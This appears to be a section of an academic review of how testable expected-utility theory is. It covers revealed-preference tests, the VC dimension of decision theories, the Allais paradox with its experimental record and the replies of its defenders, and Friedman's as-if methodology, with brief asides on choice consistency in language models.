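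This derivation shows only that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser passes. Echenique and Saito also prove the converse, that for every record that passes, there are some probabilities and a concave utility function that fit it. They give an efficient procedure for checking whether a record passes. An agent that enjoys gambling may fail their test even though it maximises expected utility. Echenique's survey describes a later method, by Matthew Polisson and colleagues, that drops the assumption of risk aversion. This method needs to find utilities only for zero and for the amounts of money in the record.

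### Approximate tests

The efficiency index, which works by shrinking budgets, is a poor guide to how badly an agent violates expected utility, since the agent with the weather tickets scores a perfect 1. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, developed a more suitable measure for bets with known odds. They let the agent's beliefs vary from one choice to the next, as long as the relative odds of any two states stay within a factor of 1 + d of the true ones. The agent's distance from expected utility is the smallest d that makes its choices consistent with expected utility under these beliefs. They prove that d is the same if the agent is assumed to have misread prices or had fluctuating utilities instead of wrong odds.

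If the tickets depended on a fair coin instead of the weather, with heads in place of rain, the agent would have to treat heads as twice as likely as tails in the first offer and half as likely in the second, so its distance would be 1.

Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to three large surveys in which 3,724 people each divided money between two accounts 25 times. The accounts were equally likely to pay out, but one was usually cheaper to fill. Only five people's choices fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. The median distance was between 2.1 and 2.7 across the surveys, so fitting the model to a typical person's choices requires assuming that the odds were wrong by a factor of more than three in at least one choice. Distance varied about as much among people with a perfect efficiency index as among everyone else. Some of them had put more money into the more expensive account,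 which no expected-utility maximiser would do when both accounts are equally likely to pay.

The same data count against the theory for far fewer people once errors are allowed for. Echenique and colleagues supposed that people misread prices to some degree, and asked how many records were still too far from expected utility to explain. Under the strictest assumption they report, they could reject the theory for 30% of people in one survey, 21% in another and 11% in the third. The shares fell when they allowed for more misreading. Nearly everyone violated the theory, but whether this refutes it for most of them depends on an auxiliary assumption about errors. Echenique and colleagues fixed the possible sources of error in advance, and they warn that a general enough model of errors would make the theory untestable.

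### Axioms that no choice can contradict

Of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, continuity is the clearest example of one that observed choices cannot refute. It implies that some small enough chance of death is worth taking for $10. An agent that refuses a one-in-a-million chance has not violated the axiom, since it might accept one in a billion. If it refuses that too, it might still accept a smaller chance, and no finite series of refusals can rule out every smaller chance.

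*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) gives a related example of an agent with no utility function. Suppose the agent ranks jobs by safety and looks at pay only to break ties. If safety and pay both vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers to jobs reproduces this ranking. But for any finite set of jobs, a utility function that gives safety a large enough weight will reproduce it. For finite sets of choices, having a complete and transitive ranking therefore has the same observable consequences as maximising a utility function.

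The agent in this example violates separability, an axiom that theorists use to guarantee a utility function when there are infinitely many options. It requires a numbered list of options, possibly endless, such that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa argues that we can accept this axiom because it has no empirical content and so does not restrict the theory. He calls it "a price we have to pay" for the mathematics.

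Dale's *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) turns Gilboa's argument into a theorem. It covers any theory of preference that we can write in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to options. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that any finite pattern of choices such a theory allows also occurs in a world that obeys the theory and whose options we can number. In that world, the list that separability requires can contain every option, so separability holds. Adding the axiom therefore rules out no finite pattern of choices that the theory allowed.

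The usual experiment cannot refute completeness because the agent has to pick an option even if it cannot rank them. Completeness fails if the agent finds neither option at least as good as the other, but an observer cannot learn this from a forced choice. Letting the agent answer "neither" might help, but the observer would then have to assume that the answer means "I cannot rank them" rather than "I don't mind".

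Even so, an axiom that no choice can contradict on its own may still affect which choices a theory rules out. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya show that two claims can jointly forbid something that neither forbids alone. Suppose a test can detect the presence of a gene but not its absence. Nothing could then refute the claim that every swan has the gene. But if we add the claim that no swan with the gene is black, the two together imply that no swan is black, and a single black swan would refute them, even if nobody had tested it for the gene.

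Some choices conflict with transitivity only if preferences are also complete. Suppose someone picks a teaching job over a nursing job with a $100 bonus, and on another occasion picks the nursing job without the bonus over the teaching job with a $100 bonus. If their preferences are complete, teaching is at least as good as nursing plus $100, which is better than nursing, which is at least as good as teaching plus $100, which is better than teaching. This is a circle, so their preferences are not transitive. But if they cannot rank the two jobs, neither choice expresses a preference, and the choices don't violate transitivity. The choices therefore show that at least one of the two axioms fails for this person, but not which one.

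Continuity also matters, because it lets an observer extend what the agent did in tested cases to similar untested ones. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert assume it for this reason when they show how an observer can approximate an agent's preferences ever more closely as the number of observed choices grows. Recovering a utility function is harder. In a later paper, *Recovering Utility* (2023), they show that utilities fitted to larger and larger sets of choices can converge to the wrong function, even when the agent's full preferences would determine the right one. For options that pay money, they prove that assuming the agent prefers more to less prevents this in many standard models.

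### How much a theory forbids

Two theories may both be refutable in principle even though one rules out far more than the other. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, compare theories in this respect by imagining a theorist, Alice, who wants to convince a journal editor, Bob. Alice cannot tamper with her experimental subject's answers, but she chooses the questions, each a choice between two options. When she reports that every answer fits her theory, Bob asks whether any answers could have failed to fit.

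A theory's VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest questionnaire for which every possible set of answers fits the theory. If Alice's questionnaire is larger than this, Bob can be sure that some set of answers would have refuted her.

The theory that preferences are complete and transitive has an infinite VC dimension, because an experimenter can keep asking about new pairs of options, such as tea or coffee, Cardiff or Bangkok, and cats or dogs, and some transitive ranking will fit whatever the subject answers. Questions that repeat options can still refute transitivity, as when a subject chooses tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) introduces a separate measure for this, the Popper dimension, which is the smallest number of further observations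 that could refute a hypothesis. For a strict ranking it is three.

Basu and Echenique's main results concern choices whose consequences depend on an uncertain state of the world. They treat the payoffs as already measured in utility, so only the agent's beliefs are unknown. With two states, rain and dry, the only unknown is the probability of rain. If one answer shows that the agent puts it below 30% and another that the agent puts it above 60%, the two answers refute expected utility. More states mean more unknown probabilities, but the VC dimension grows only in proportion to the number of states. With ten states, 11 questions are enough to satisfy Bob.

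The two best-known rivals were designed for people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. In Choquet expected utility, the weights an agent gives to rain and to no rain need not add up to one. For this model, Alice would need more than 250 questions to satisfy Bob with ten states, and more than 180,000 with twenty. In max–min expected utility, the agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. For this model, no finite number of questions is enough when there are three or more states.

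These results favour expected utility, but they assume we know the agent's utilities. Suppose instead that we know the odds but not the utility of money. Alice can ask whether the subject prefers $15 to a coin toss between $10 and $20, then $35 to a coin toss between $30 and $40, and so on. A utility function can be concave in one range and convex in the next, so it can fit any answers. Without some restriction on utility, the VC dimension of expected utility is infinite too. Restrictions also help the rival models. Basu and Echenique note that max–min has a finite VC dimension if we limit how complicated the agent's set of probabilities can be.

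The VC dimension also determines whether an observer can learn to predict the agent. Basu and Echenique apply to preferences a machine-learning result that a theory guarantees accurate predictions after enough randomly drawn choices only if its dimension is finite. The number of choices needed rises in proportion to the dimension. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, found that the standard models of how people discount future payoffs need relatively few choices, because their dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of time periods. A flexible rival to expected utility may therefore fit past choices better but predict new ones worse.

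### Tests that are easy to pass

A questionnaire that could refute a theory may be unlikely to do so even when the theory is false of the agent. Suppose an agent with no preferences chooses between tea and coffee, coffee and milk, and milk and tea by flipping a coin each time. Of the eight equally likely patterns of answers, only two are cyclic (such as tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea), so the agent's answers are transitive 75% of the time.

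Statisticians call the chance that a test rejects a false hypothesis its *power*. Against a coin-flipper, this test has a power of only 25%. Power rises quickly with more options if all the agent's choices must fit a single ranking. A coin-flipper who compares every pair of options passes that test 37.5% of the time with four options, and about one time in ten million with ten. But researchers often report the share of triples that are transitive, and a coin-flipper's expected score on that measure is 75% however many options there are. A score of 80% for a person or a language model is therefore only five percentage points better than expected from coin-flipping.

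Tests with budgets have the same weakness. An agent that spends its whole budget on both Monday and Tuesday, but picks a random point on each day's budget line, violates GARP only one time in nine. Both purchases must land in the third of their line where they would have been cheaper on the other day. The weather tickets are an extreme case. The agent had $1 to spend in the first offer and $4 in the second, and at the first prices it could not have afforded anything that used up the $4, so it would have satisfied GARP whatever it bought.

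Coin-flipping is also a weak baseline. An agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet gives transitive answers about any number of options, and a utility function that ranks the options alphabetically fits all of those answers. To detect this rule, an observer has to rename the options and ask again, assuming that an agent with real preferences among the options would not care what they are called.

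## Human choices that broke the axioms, and how defenders replied

Researchers began testing expected utility on people in the late 1940s, and the first results were mildly encouraging. In 1952, however, Maurice Allais presented two questions that many people answer in a way no utility function fits, and the theory's defenders have had to explain those answers ever since.

### Measuring utility with dice

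In 1948 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, began planning an experiment at Harvard to measure how much small sums of money were worth to people. They ran it the next year with ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Each person had a dollar to play with and saw a hand of poker dice, such as 66431. They could refuse to play, or they could roll five dice, winning a stated prize if they beat the hand and losing 5 cents if they didn't. Mosteller and Nogee told them the odds and varied the prize. They counted a person who accepted a gamble half the time as indifferent to it.

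Let refusing have a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If the chance of winning is p, indifference means that p × u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(prize) = (1 − p) ÷ p. If the dice beat a hand one time in six, the prize that left someone indifferent had a utility of 5. Seven hands gave seven points on each person's utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee obtained a curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it.

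Mosteller and Nogee then tested the curves by using them to predict choices about more complicated gambles, which offered one prize for beating the weaker of two hands and another for beating both. They judged these predictions "not so good as might be hoped" but right in their general direction.

The misses may have occurred because people misunderstood odds such as 10.17 to 1, enjoyed gambling for its own sake, or treated small chances as larger than they were, rather than because the theory was wrong. At Stanford in 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to remove these complications. They used only even chances. In pilot studies people had often preferred to bet on heads rather than tails, so the experimenters made dice with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. People did not care which syllable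 won, which suggested that they thought the two equally likely. Nearly every choice was between two gambles, so any pleasure in gambling would count equally for both.

Davidson, Suppes and Siegel placed bounds on the utility curves of 15 of their 19 students. They measured ten of the 15 again, a few days to several weeks later, and nine had curves very similar to their first ones. This is good evidence that the students' preferences were stable. It is weaker evidence for expected utility, because every gamble had two equally likely outcomes. Someone who always gave too much weight to the worse outcome would also have produced the same curve twice.

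Friedman and Savage thought the Harvard results justified "mild optimism" about the theory, while Allais and other critics thought them inconclusive. The stakes in both experiments were a few cents or dollars. Suppes conceded in 1961 that such findings were too fragile to support the claims made for utility theory, and called for measurements of more important decisions.

### Allais's two questions

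Allais asked people to choose between large hypothetical sums in French francs, though later writers usually put the questions in dollars. The first choice is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million, both with nothing otherwise. Many people choose A and D.

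Write u(1) for the utility of $1 million, and so on. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1),

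which is the opposite of what the first choice required. With u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1, the first choice needs u(1) to be above 10/11 and the second needs it to be below 10/11. The contradiction does not depend on how people feel about money, since no values of u(0), u(1) and u(5) satisfy both inequalities.

The clash with the independence axiom is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble:

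| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

For tickets 1 to 11, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person picks. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

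How many people choose A and D depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". The table shows some of this variation in experiments by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016). The last column gives the share who chose B and C, which violates independence in the opposite direction.

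| Experiment | People | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Fits expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, standard wording | 236 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, gambles in stages | 212 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 401 | $5.7 million, imaginary | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 524 | $28, real | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
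| Huck and Müller, students | 74 | $28, real | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues | 156 | $29, real | 50.6% | 5.8% | 43.6% |

People who flipped a coin for each answer would fit expected utility half the time, so a figure near 50% does not support the theory. They would also choose A and D as often as B and C, but participants in Conlisk's standard version clearly did not.

Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that stating the gambles as plain lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, adds about 13 percentage points to the share choosing A and D. This pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one. In Allais's version, B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. The opposite pattern tends to appear when the experimenter splits this probability evenly between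 the top prize and nothing, as Baillon and colleagues did.

### Savage's second thoughts

Allais asked Savage a version of the questions in Paris in 1952, while Savage was working on *Foundations of Statistics*. Guala (1999) recounts in *Economics and the Laboratory* that Savage answered as most people do and so violated his own theory. He later changed his answer.

In the book, Savage explained the change by laying out the tickets as above. If the ticket drawn is between 12 and 100, his choice makes no difference. If it is between 1 and 11, both choices depend on whether he would give up the smaller prize for ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He decided that he would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He still felt some attraction to his original answers, but he thought he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a car buyer who finds the price of a radio trifling next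 to that of the car, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

Savage thought the axioms were open to challenge. He held that someone who still violated the sure-thing principle (his version of independence) after careful reflection would have to abandon or modify it. After reflecting on it himself, he no longer wanted to violate it.

Allais replied that Savage had biased the test. The table draws attention to the tickets on which the options differ, which are the only ones that matter under expected-utility theory. Savage had presented Allais's example without Allais's own theory, in which people reasonably care about how widely the possible results are spread, and certainty can have a value that is missed when each ticket is considered separately. Guala concludes that people should see both theories before being asked whether they made a mistake.

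Allais and Savage exchanged letters from December 1951 to March 1953 without agreeing. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, attributes this to their different ideas of what an axiom is. Allais took every axiom to be an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, whereas Savage took the axioms as a general characterisation.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

A defender can keep the axioms by changing something else, and is sometimes right to do so. Such a reply should be judged by whether it rules out some further choice that an experimenter can look for.

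One reply is to describe the outcomes differently. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 11 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, which may feel much worse than drawing a losing ticket with D, when losing was likely anyway. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. For example, let u(0) = 0, u(1) = 0.9 and u(5) = 1. D then has an expected utility of 0.100, and C has 0.099. A has 0.9, and B has 0.901 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing with regret, so A is higher than B as long as that utility is below −0.1.

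Redescribing outcomes to include the alternatives on offer can make the axioms untestable. If "$1 million when B was also on offer" can be a different outcome from "$1 million when C was also on offer", no outcome ever occurs in two questions, so no two answers can conflict. Redescription also fits badly with Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. The agent would have to rank acts that bring regret at missing a certain million even when nobody had offered one.

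Regret becomes a real explanation once its defender says when people feel it, because it then makes predictions that could fail. Suppose people regret a loss when they know that the other option would have paid. If C and D use the same numbered tickets, someone who takes D and draws ticket 11 knows that C would have paid a million. D should therefore be less attractive than when the gambles use separate draws.

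Conlisk's version of the gambles, which splits them into stages, offers a related test of regret. People have an 11% chance of reaching a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Losing at that point should hurt equally in both of Allais's questions, so if regret explains the pattern, few people should choose both A and D. The share who did fell from 43.6% to 10.8%, but this may be just because the staged version is easier to understand.

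Perhaps people dislike any chance of ending up with nothing, which only A avoids, whether or not they would feel regret. The dislike has to attach to the possibility itself, because no value of u(0), however low, removes the contradiction. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) call this the "zero effect" and report laboratory evidence for it, but little or none for a special attraction to certainty. If the experimenter replaced "nothing" with a small prize, an aversion to zero would no longer favour A, but an attraction to certainty still would.

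### Blaming random error

People misread questions, lose concentration and change their minds, so a few violations are no threat to the theory. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility but ticks the wrong box with the same probability e in each question. Someone who really prefers A and C then answers A and D with probability e × (1 − e), and B and C with the same probability. The two violations are also equally likely for someone who really prefers B and D. If such errors were the only cause of violations, the two kinds would therefore be equally common, but in Conlisk's standard version their frequencies were 43.6% and 6.8%.

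A defender can add that one question is harder than the other and so produces more mistakes, which explains some of the imbalance. But if everyone errs at the same rate on a given question, and less than half the time, the majority of answers must match what most people prefer. Most people could then choose A in one question and D in the other only by an accident of sampling. Yet 62.7% of 102 students gave that pair of answers in an experiment with imaginary prizes by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren (2007). Error is a better explanation for Huck and Müller's students, since only six of 74 violated the theory when they played for small sums.

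The longest argument about error concerns transitivity. After their work with dice, Davidson and Suppes tried to measure how much seven music students valued classical records. The students made so many circular choices that even ranking the records was hard. Moscati thinks most of the students found the records too similar.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce such circles. Each had a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so people may choose the larger prize. The first and last gambles differ noticeably in their chances, so people may choose the better chance, which closes the circle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to this pattern. Each of them compared every pair 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person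 chose it more than half the time, and concluded that people's preferences could be intransitive.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected to this way of counting. A person whose ranking changes from moment to moment can choose A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not, without ever having a circular preference. The same can happen in the model with several rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models. Regenwetter and colleagues proposed instead that each answer comes from some transitive ranking, and that the rankings can occur in any proportions.

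This may sound too flexible to test, but it has a strict consequence. Write P(x, y) for the share of the time that someone chooses x over y. The person must rank x above y and y above z at the same moment at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1 of the time. At each of those moments they also rank x above z. Therefore

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time each, but x over z only 70% of the time, fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. Under Tversky's rule, the first person fails and the second passes.

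Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data and found that six of his eight subjects violated it, but chance could easily explain all but one of the violations. They repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both by the same person. Chance alone could produce about that many at the 5% level they used.

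A test that rarely rejects anything could have given the same result, so Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities broke the condition. Their test caught 76.6% of them. However, they picked these probabilities at random, so the figure does not show how often the test would catch someone following the particular rule Tversky had in mind. The statistical question is also not fully settled. In 2005 Jay Myung, George Karabatsos and Geoffrey Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of Tversky's data, and their results supported his conclusion, though none of the models was a mixture of rankings.

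On balance, the error reply defends transitivity well, because it implied a strict prediction that mostly held. But a person whose ranking keeps changing has no single utility function, so an observer who measures the utility of $40 today cannot simply use it to predict tomorrow's choice. Defending transitivity also does nothing to defend independence.

### Restricting the domain

Huck and Müller's results suggest a different defence, that the theory may apply to people who are playing for real money and understand their options. Scientists often limit a theory's scope in this way, and there is some evidence for doing so here. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak asked two Yale students to price gambles, and found that the students' answers fitted expected utility better as they got used to the task.

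But this restriction makes the theory much less useful, because people often want advice or predictions about large, unfamiliar decisions that they will face only once. Suppes had hoped to extend the theory to such decisions. Allais's questions involve very large sums, and Blavatskyy and colleagues point out that if large prizes encourage the Allais pattern, people may be more likely to show it in the rare cases where the stakes are high.

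Restricting the theory to small, real prizes also implies that violations should be rare with such prizes. In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, the money was real and the top prize was $29, yet nearly half the participants violated independence, most of them by choosing B and C. A defender could now also exclude gambles that split the probability evenly. But without an independent reason for the exclusion, they would be defining the theory's domain as the set of experiments in which it has worked.

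### Turning the theory into a norm

Guala reports that before the Paris conference people mainly understood expected utility as a description of behaviour, and that many of its defenders afterwards began to present it as a theory of how a rational person should choose. He compares this with how some mathematicians defended Leonhard Euler's formula relating the faces, edges and corners of solid shapes. When someone found a solid that broke the formula, they replied that it was not a real polyhedron, a move the philosopher Imre Lakatos called "monster-barring". If "rational" just means "obeys the axioms", then no choice can show that the axioms are wrong about rationality, and the axioms give nobody a reason to obey them.

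Oskar Morgenstern's milder defence was that the axioms apply only to people who accept them. Someone who accepts independence and then chooses A and D has made a mistake by their own standards. But this leaves open whether anyone should accept independence.

The usual argument that people should obey the independence axiom goes back to a hint by the statistician Herman Rubin, and Mongin sets it out with decision trees. Suppose you have an 11% chance of getting to choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble on $5 million, and otherwise you receive a fixed sum. You must commit to an option now. Whether the fixed sum is $1 million or nothing seems irrelevant, since you receive it only if you never get to choose. If it is irrelevant, you should commit to the same option in both cases, and if these cases are equivalent to Allais's questions, you should not choose both A and D. A follower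 of Allais can accept every step except that equivalence. People in Conlisk's experiment did treat the staged and unstaged gambles differently, but this doesn't settle whether they should.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky tested Savage's standard, which was what people accept after reflection. They gave 29 people Allais's questions, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked again. Violating the axiom remained the most common response. Decades later, researchers repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had violated the axiom, 32 switched to obeying it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading Allais's, so the rate of violation hardly changed.

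Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people about the axiom first. In their experiment, 83% of people wanted their choices to obey it, and three-quarters of those then broke it. When shown the conflict, 34% of the people who had broken the axiom changed their choices and 16% gave up the axiom. Both results may be right, since a principle can look more compelling in general than in a particular case. Neither result supports the view that everyone who violates independence will recognise it as a mistake.

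The main drawback of this reply is that a norm alone doesn't predict behaviour. A forecast also requires assuming that people follow the norm, and the answers to Allais's questions are evidence about whether they do.

### What rival theories predict better

Among those who wanted a better description, the best-known proposal was prospect theory, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1979. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), and it measures outcomes as gains or losses instead of as total wealth. If v is the value of a gain and v(0) = 0, preferring A to B requires

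v(1) > w(0.10)·v(5) + w(0.89)·v(1),

and preferring D to C requires

w(0.10)·v(5) > w(0.11)·v(1).

Both can hold if w(0.11) + w(0.89) is less than 1. This means raising the chance of a million from 89% to certainty matters more to people than raising it from zero to 11%. Expected utility does not allow this, because its weights are the probabilities, and 0.11 and 0.89 add up to 1.

By assuming that people give extra weight to small chances of a large gain or loss, the theory also explains why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. It predicts that people who avoid risk over gains will seek it over losses. Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern with imaginary money, but Blavatskyy and colleagues report that Susan Laury and Charles Holt (2008) found it was no longer the most common one when the money was real.

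If the formula gives a 1% chance a weight of 3%, a lottery with a hundred different prizes, all between $9.00 and $9.99, can score higher than a certain $10. Rank-dependent theories avoid this problem by applying the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, so the weights in any gamble add up to 1. Kahneman and Tversky adopted this approach in 1992.

Mongin objects that theories that weight probabilities are more general than expected utility only in that they rule out less. If the weights can be anything, the theory permits Allais's pattern without predicting it. Fixing the weights in advance solves this, but the theory can then fail tests, as expected utility can. Kahneman and Tversky assumed that the weights of any two chances that add up to 100% sum to less than 1. Baillon and colleagues' questions used chances of 40% and 60% instead of Allais's 11% and 89%,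 and for these the same assumption predicts violations in Allais's direction. Violations in the opposite direction were more common, by 43.6% to 5.8%.

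## The model as a deliberate simplification

Expected utility mispredicts many human choices, and its rivals have failures of their own. These errors may matter less than they seem to if the model is a deliberate simplification. Physicists get useful answers by calculating with frictionless planes, which do not exist. Economists often defend expected utility in the same way, but a false assumption is useful only under certain conditions.

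### Why a frictionless plane works

Without friction, a block sliding down a 30-degree ramp accelerates at g × sin 30°, or 4.9 metres per second squared. Friction opposes a real block's motion with a force equal to a coefficient μ times the force pressing the block against the ramp. The acceleration is then g × (sin 30° − μ × cos 30°), which is about 4.05 if μ is 0.1. A physicist can measure μ separately by dragging the block along a level table, or can polish the ramp and watch the acceleration rise towards 4.9.

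Philosophers call a simplification a Galilean idealisation when the physicist can name the neglected factor, knows the direction and size of its effect, and can put it back. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, gives the example of Newton, who derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion by treating the sun as motionless, although the earth's pull moves it slightly.

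People who use the simple formula know that friction isn't zero. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, lists four things they may mean by leaving it out. They may think friction is too small to matter for their purpose, or that the formula applies only to ramps where it is small. They may want to keep the mathematics manageable, or plan to add friction later. An economist who calls expected utility "only a simplification" could mean any of these. Keeping the mathematics manageable is the easiest reason to defend, but it gives no reason to think the answers are close to the truth.

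### Friedman's billiard player

In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used expected utility to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. This required a utility curve that is concave at some levels of wealth and convex at others, and they expected readers to object that nobody consults such a curve. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, quotes their reply that people need only behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". On this reading, the only test of the model is whether it predicts the relevant decisions accurately enough.

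In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) extended this reasoning to economics in general. He suggested that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the equations of motion, judges every angle by eye and calculates instantly. No player does this, but someone who could not achieve roughly the same results would not be an expert. Friedman thought that firms similarly behave roughly as if they were maximising profit, because competition tends to eliminate those that stray too far from doing so.

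Friedman thought an as-if formula could be used only in some circumstances, so a hypothesis must state where it works or how large its errors will be in various circumstances. In a vacuum, a ball dropped from 64 feet lands after two seconds. A compact ball dropped from a roof at that height takes almost exactly as long, but a feather takes much longer, although the air pressure is the same.

### Past success and new cases

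Most methodologists dislike Friedman's essay, as Hausman (2012) notes in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, but it is still influential. One objection is that if we do not know why a formula has succeeded, its past success is weak evidence that it will work in new cases.

Another of Friedman's examples shows the difficulty. He supposes that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each sought the most sunlight and could move at once to any free position. This correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side. If someone builds a high wall south of the tree in August, the as-if hypothesis implies that the leaves rearrange themselves immediately. Anyone who knows that sunlight helps leaves to grow will expect the change to take much longer. Both accounts fit the old observations, but we need to know the mechanism to see that the new case is different. Friedman prefers the growth account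 too, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. He concedes that the as-if hypothesis holds only in certain circumstances, and adds, "I do not know what these circumstances are".

The billiard player raises the same problem. Players become experts by making good shots on level tables, which gives us little reason to expect good shots on a tilted one. A player who really did the calculations could allow for the tilt at once, while one who relied on practised habits would miss for a while. If developers keep only the AI systems that do well on certain tasks, we can expect those systems to choose well on similar tasks, but have much less reason to expect them to do so on different ones.

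Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, argues that a successful prediction confirms a hypothesis less if the assumptions behind it are false. He distinguishes these assumptions from those about the conditions of a test, such as the absence of air. Mäki thinks Friedman's comparison with a vacuum obscures this difference. When physicists ignore the air, they leave out a disturbance, and economists do the same when they ignore motives other than profit. Maximisation corresponds to gravity, the one force the physicists keep. They can ignore the air because gravity really pulls on the ball. If nothing inside an agent works even roughly like maximisation, then its other tendencies aren't disturbing anything, and it is misleading to call them "friction".

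### Benchmarks and analogies

The German sociologist Max Weber used rationality more modestly. He explained social events with "pure types", models of how people with certain beliefs and aims would act if nothing interfered. To study a panic on the stock exchange, he proposed first working out what investors would have done without irrational emotions, then using those emotions to explain how their actual behaviour differed. As Lee points out, Weber treated this as a convenient method, like assuming a vacuum in physics, and did not think people are mostly rational.

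In what Mäki calls a benchmark use, the factors left out of a model explain the gap between the model's result and what happened. Suppose calm investors would have responded to bad news by pushing a share price from 100 down to 90, but the price fell to 70. Fear and error then have to explain the remaining 20. This use can be helpful even if nobody acts rationally, but it depends on getting the benchmark right. If the investors had good reason to expect bankruptcy, calm ones might also have pushed the price to 70, and then there was no panic to explain. The method therefore needs separate evidence of what investors believed.

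*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) suggests that many economists treat a model as an imaginary case to compare with real ones, rather than as a general rule. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, the first should offer the smallest possible amount and the second should accept it. In experiments, people behave differently. This refutes the model as a general rule, but economists who treat it as a case can keep it alongside the experiment. When they have to predict a real negotiation, they ask whether it is more like the model or the experiment.

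Gilboa and colleagues describe economists as treating models as cases to compare with real situations, without claiming that this is the best method. A case cannot be wrong, so the model becomes testable only when someone commits in advance to a way of judging similarity and turning it into predictions. The judgment can also depend on wording. They point out that it seems unlikely that a shopper consciously maximises a function but quite plausible that the shopper's choices are transitive, even though in simple settings the two descriptions fit the same choices. This effect of wording explains why axioms persuade people, but it gives no extra evidence that the model fits.

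### What is the friction?

For expected utility to work like the frictionless plane, we need to know what it leaves out. The usual candidates are habits, context and limited computation.

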